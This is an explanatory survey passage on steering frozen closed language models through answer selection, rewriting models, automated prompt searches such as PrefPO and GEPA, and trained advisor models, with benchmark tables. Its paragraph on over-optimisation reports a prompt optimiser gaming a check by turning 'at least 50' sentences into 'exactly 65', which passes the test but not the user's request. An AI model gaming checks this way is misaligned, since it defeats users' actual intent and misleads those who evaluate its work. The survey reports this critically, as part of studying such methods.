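RLHF and DPO over-optimise too, but the problem is easier to correct with best-of-N. A customer who finds that 100 answers are too many can request 16 next time, whereas a developer who has trained a model for too long has to return to an earlier copy of the weights.

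### Correcting the answer with a second model

Choosing among the frozen model's answers cannot help if none of them is good enough, but a second model can rewrite an answer before the user sees it. Pan and colleagues count the refinement of finished answers as training-free alignment, meaning that the large model stays unchanged, although the rewriting model may need training.

Aligner, a method from 2024, trains a small model for this purpose. Each training example consists of a question x, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$, and the loss is

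$$-\log \mu(y_c \mid x, y_o)$$

where μ is the small model. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. Training first includes examples in which the correct response is to copy the original, so that the model learns to leave good answers alone.

A preference pair has the same parts if we treat the preferred answer as a correction of the rejected one. But such pairs are less precise training examples than real corrections, because two people or models may have written the answers independently. The small model could then learn to replace a whole answer when it only needed to fix a sentence.

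Rewriting needs one answer from the frozen model and one from the small model, however low the probability that the frozen model gives the desired answer, so the limit of 1 divided by that probability no longer applies. The same small model can also correct answers from several closed models, including newer versions of the one it was trained to correct, though its corrections may suit their answers less well.

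The drawback is that the small model writes the final text. A frozen model may produce a correct proof that the small model cannot follow, and the rewrite can introduce an error. A customer can score both versions and keep the original when the rewrite scores lower, but that again requires a scorer that can rank them correctly.

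## Steering a frozen model through its prompt

A customer who cannot change a model's weights can still change its prompt. Choosing an instruction by its DPO loss, as in an earlier example, requires log-probabilities that most leading closed models no longer return. Without them, the customer has to generate new answers from the frozen model with different prompts and have someone compare them.

### Searching for a prompt by comparing answers

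Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, turn such comparisons into an automatic search. The customer supplies a starting prompt and a written description of a good answer. The program makes a second version of the prompt if there is only one, and then repeats five steps:

1. Pick two prompts at random from the pool.
2. Have the frozen model answer with each of them.
3. Show the answers to a judge model, which picks the better set and explains what is wrong with the other. The judge doesn't see the prompts.
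4. Give the losing prompt and the explanation to another model, which rewrites the prompt.
5. Add the new prompt to the pool.

Step 3 produces a preference label, as in online DPO. DPO would then take a gradient step, but step 4 instead edits a few sentences of the losing prompt. It edits that prompt because the explanation describes its faults, and the new version may be better than the winning prompt.

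The experiments used only 15 comparisons, one per round, so a person could replace the judge model. Each comparison can cover 50 answers per prompt, but that is still far less work than labelling the tens of thousands of pairs in an online DPO run.

With GPT-4o as the frozen model and GPT-5 as judge and rewriter, average accuracy on nine reasoning tasks rose from 71.3% to 87.5% when the judge had access to the correct answers, and to 83.9% when it did not. An existing prompt with worked examples reached 82.9%. On a task about ambiguous sentences, accuracy dropped from 81.8% to 67.7% without the correct answers, probably because the judge could not identify which answers were right.

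Prompt searches can over-optimise too. In a test of precise instructions, the rival method TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which passes the check but is not what the user asked for. A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's for such tricks. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the absolute figures are probably too high. A customer can at least spot such a trick by reading the prompt, which is impossible with a change to billions of weights.

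### GEPA and reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searches for better prompts using scores instead of pairwise preferences. It runs a prompt on a few training examples and collects the model's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as compiler error messages. A language model uses these to propose a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger validation set.

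The program doesn't always continue from the prompt with the best average, because the search then often stops finding better prompts. Suppose three prompts get these results on three validation problems.

| Prompt | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Prompt A does at least as well as C on every problem, so the program ignores C. B has a lower average than A but solves a problem that A cannot. The program chooses between A and B in proportion to the number of problems on which each is best, so it continues from A two thirds of the time and from B one third. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt.

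Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, whose weights they could change. GRPO used 24,000 attempts at each task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
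| PUPA, protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA leads by 6 points on average, but nearly all of that comes from the two tasks that involve finding documents. On the other four, its average lead is 0.7 points. GRPO changed only a LoRA adapter, though training all the weights gave a similar result. The paper notes that other GRPO projects use as many as hundreds of thousands of attempts, so GRPO might have caught up if given more attempts.

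*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such comparisons mix three things: what behaviour a method can produce, how efficiently it searches, and how much information the feedback contains. GEPA read written feedback, whereas GRPO received a single number per attempt. The result shows that a prompt search can learn a lot from few attempts, but it doesn't show that prompts can achieve everything training can.

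GEPA also works on closed models. It raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised the same baseline to 62.0.

Later tests had mixed results. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to look for an instruction that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found none better than the original. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) reports that a simpler agent that keeps revising a single prompt rivals GEPA with 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer attempts. On a customer support task, neither method improved on the starting prompt.

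### Choosing the prompt and the number of answers together

A customer can combine a better prompt with best-of-N sampling or a majority vote among several answers. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two questions to show that the best prompt for sampling one answer may not be the best for sampling ten.

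| | Correct on question 1 | Correct on question 2 | Average with one answer | Average with a vote among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 40% | 90% | 65% | 63% |
| Prompt 2 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 77% |

Voting helps when more than half of the answers are correct and hurts when fewer are. With the first prompt, voting lowers accuracy on question 1 from 40% to 27%, and question 2 has little room to improve. With the second prompt, both questions improve. Best-of-N can also reverse the ranking of the two prompts. If a program can recognise a correct answer, four samples give an average accuracy of 94% with the first prompt and 98% with the second.

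The IAPO method treats each combination of a prompt and a number of answers as a separate candidate. It draws a fixed total number of samples over several rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. It can reuse samples, since 32 answers to a question also make four groups of eight. As few as 5,000 samples were enough to find good combinations among several hundred or more.

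Mahmud and colleagues measured reward minus the cost of generating the answers, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. Across six test settings, two of them artificial, choosing the prompt and the number of answers together scored up to 25% higher than choosing the prompt first and then the number, and up to 50% higher than choosing only the prompt. On a set of common-sense questions, choosing the prompt first worked about as well as choosing both together.

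### Training a model to rewrite prompts

The searches described so far produce a single prompt to use for every request, whereas a trained helper can write different text for each one. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early helper built directly from preference pairs. The researchers showed ChatGPT a user's prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and asked it to rewrite the prompt so that a model would be more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. This turned about 14,000 preference pairs into pairs of original and improved prompts. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to produce the improved prompt from the original alone.

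GPT-4 compared the answers to rewritten prompts with the answers to the originals. Wins exceeded losses by 22 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 10 for GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the prompts itself, without any preference data, its margin was only 4.6 points, so most of the benefit came from that data.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model that they could train with DPO. Rewriting prompts and DPO scored within 0.2 points of each other. DPO alone beat the original model by 20 points, and DPO with rewritten prompts beat it by 29, so the two methods partly complement each other. However, the rewriter sometimes altered a passage that the user wanted summarised.

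### Training a model to give advice

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, leave the user's request alone and add advice to it. A small open-weight model, the advisor, reads the request x and writes advice a. The frozen model reads both and writes the answer y, which receives a reward. The aim is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi(a \mid x),\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{frozen}}(y \mid x, a)}\big[ r(x,y) \big]$$

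where φ stands for the advisor's weights. The advisor writes several pieces of advice for the same request, and GRPO compares the rewards that follow. The update needs only these rewards and the gradients of the advisor's own log-probabilities, so training works through an interface that returns only text.

Training an advisor on 200 examples, with 20 passes and 8 pieces of advice per example in each pass, takes 32,000 calls to the model it advises. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained each advisor with a cheaper model and then used it with a stronger one.

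| Task | Frozen model | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating taxes, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini (used in training) | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translating Kalamang, a language with few speakers, into English, similarity to a reference | GPT-4o mini (used in training) | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Fixing software, average number of steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash (used in training) | 19.1 | 14.4 |
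| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

The gain on taxes is large, but the test had only 25 problems, all from the easiest level. In translation, the advisor made up for knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked. GPT-5 mostly had that knowledge, and its score was already close to a human expert's 51.6. On a set of mathematics problems, advice did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results.

On the tax task, the frozen GPT-4.1 mini attempted an answer, received advice on it and revised it. Advice from an untrained advisor lowered its accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. This suggests that the trained advisor helped through the content of its advice, not just by giving the model a second try.

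### Preferences that differ between users

Advisors did best at learning what individual users like. In one test, five named users wanted reviews of different lengths, from 10 to 1,000 words, and no prompt stated these preferences. The reward was

$$\frac{1}{1 + |L - L^*| / L^*}$$

where L is the length of the review and L* the preferred length. A user who wants 10 words gives a 15-word review a reward of 0.67 and a 500-word review 0.02. Before training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words for a user who wanted 10. Afterwards it recommended 8 to 10.

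Two other tests covered reading level and the style of worked solutions in mathematics. Across the three, GPT-5 with an advisor earned 85–100% of the possible reward, while prompts from GEPA and another search method earned 40–60%. A single prompt has to describe every user, and the frozen model has to pick out the right description. With 100 users, even a prompt that listed all the correct lengths raised GPT-4o mini's reward only from 0.62 to 0.63, while an advisor raised it to 0.85.

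These preferences were artificial and much simpler than real ones. The advisor's instructions also included a hint to consider length. Without that hint, the advisor learned equally well but needed up to 20 passes through the data instead of 5.

### The weights that change

Training an advisor has the same four requirements as a DPO step, and the customer can meet them because the advisor is an open-weight model. The closed model's provider only has to supply text. So these methods still need write access to the advisor's weights, but not to those of the model that writes the answers.

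One could also train an advisor with DPO. The customer would sample two pieces of advice for the same request, have the frozen model answer once with each, and ask a person which answer is better. The advice that led to the better answer would become the preferred item in a preference pair. An ordinary preference dataset can't be used directly because it contains answers but no advice, so Cheng and colleagues had to convert theirs first.

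When the answering model's weights can be changed, training it directly still improves results more than steering it through its prompt. Asawa and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights to advise one with 7 billion on the Kalamang translations, which raised the score from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the larger model directly raised it to 42.4, so the advisor achieved about 70% of that gain in this one comparison.

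### Tests from the second half of 2026

In *AdviSD* (September 2026), Agrawal, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to advise two newer closed models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns. The lead author is not the Agrawal behind GEPA.

| Help given to the frozen model | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
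| Prompt from GEPA | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| Advice from an untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Advice from a second copy of the frozen model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Advice from Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Advice from Qwen3-8B trained with AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

Plain GRPO trains the advisor on whether an attempt succeeded, without identifying which piece of advice was at fault. AdviSD adds corrections from another model that reviews failed attempts, but ignores corrections at points where the advice seems to have made no difference. Finding those points requires the probabilities of the frozen model's response with and without the advice. The closed models don't provide these probabilities, so the advisor estimates them. Without this filter, AdviSD scored 62.7% and 59.7%, only slightly better than GRPO.

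The same GEPA prompts lowered scores on every part of four other tests, while the same AdviSD advisors raised the average by 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude.

In October, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), who also developed PrefPO, published *RLPE*, which uses GRPO to train a helper model with 9 billion weights. The helper reads ten of a frozen model's attempts and writes one reusable prompt, so it isn't needed afterwards. On a set of puzzles, its prompts raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 35% to 52%, compared with 45% for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same puzzles, the helper's prompts lowered the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano by 2.7 points and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.7.

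### Ignored advice, longer prompts and replaced models

A frozen model may ignore advice in its prompt. Asawa and colleagues tried letting the model choose when to request advice, and found that frontier models rarely did. Developers also can't train the frozen model to follow advice more closely, because they can't access its weights.

Prompts also take up space in every request. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a prompt from 358 to 1,599 tokens and raised two accuracy scores by 1.5 and 2.8 points. Over a million requests, that adds 1.24 billion tokens for the model to read. The customer has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra tokens, which a DPO-trained model doesn't need.

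An advisor that writes new advice for each request adds a call to a second model. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), which trains advisors by supervised fine-tuning, this is one fast call to a small model. Asking the frozen model for a first attempt before giving it advice, as in the tax test, doubles the number of calls to that more expensive model.

The provider can also replace or retire the frozen model. The customer keeps the prompt and the advisor when this happens, but loses any hosted fine-tuned versions of the model. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini will disappear when OpenAI shuts that model down, while the tax advisor trained with it will still work with other models, though perhaps not as well. In the *AdviSD* experiments, advisors moved between Gemini and Claude still helped, but less than advisors trained for the model they were used with. After a replacement,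 the customer therefore has to test the old prompt or advisor again, and may have to repeat the search or the training.
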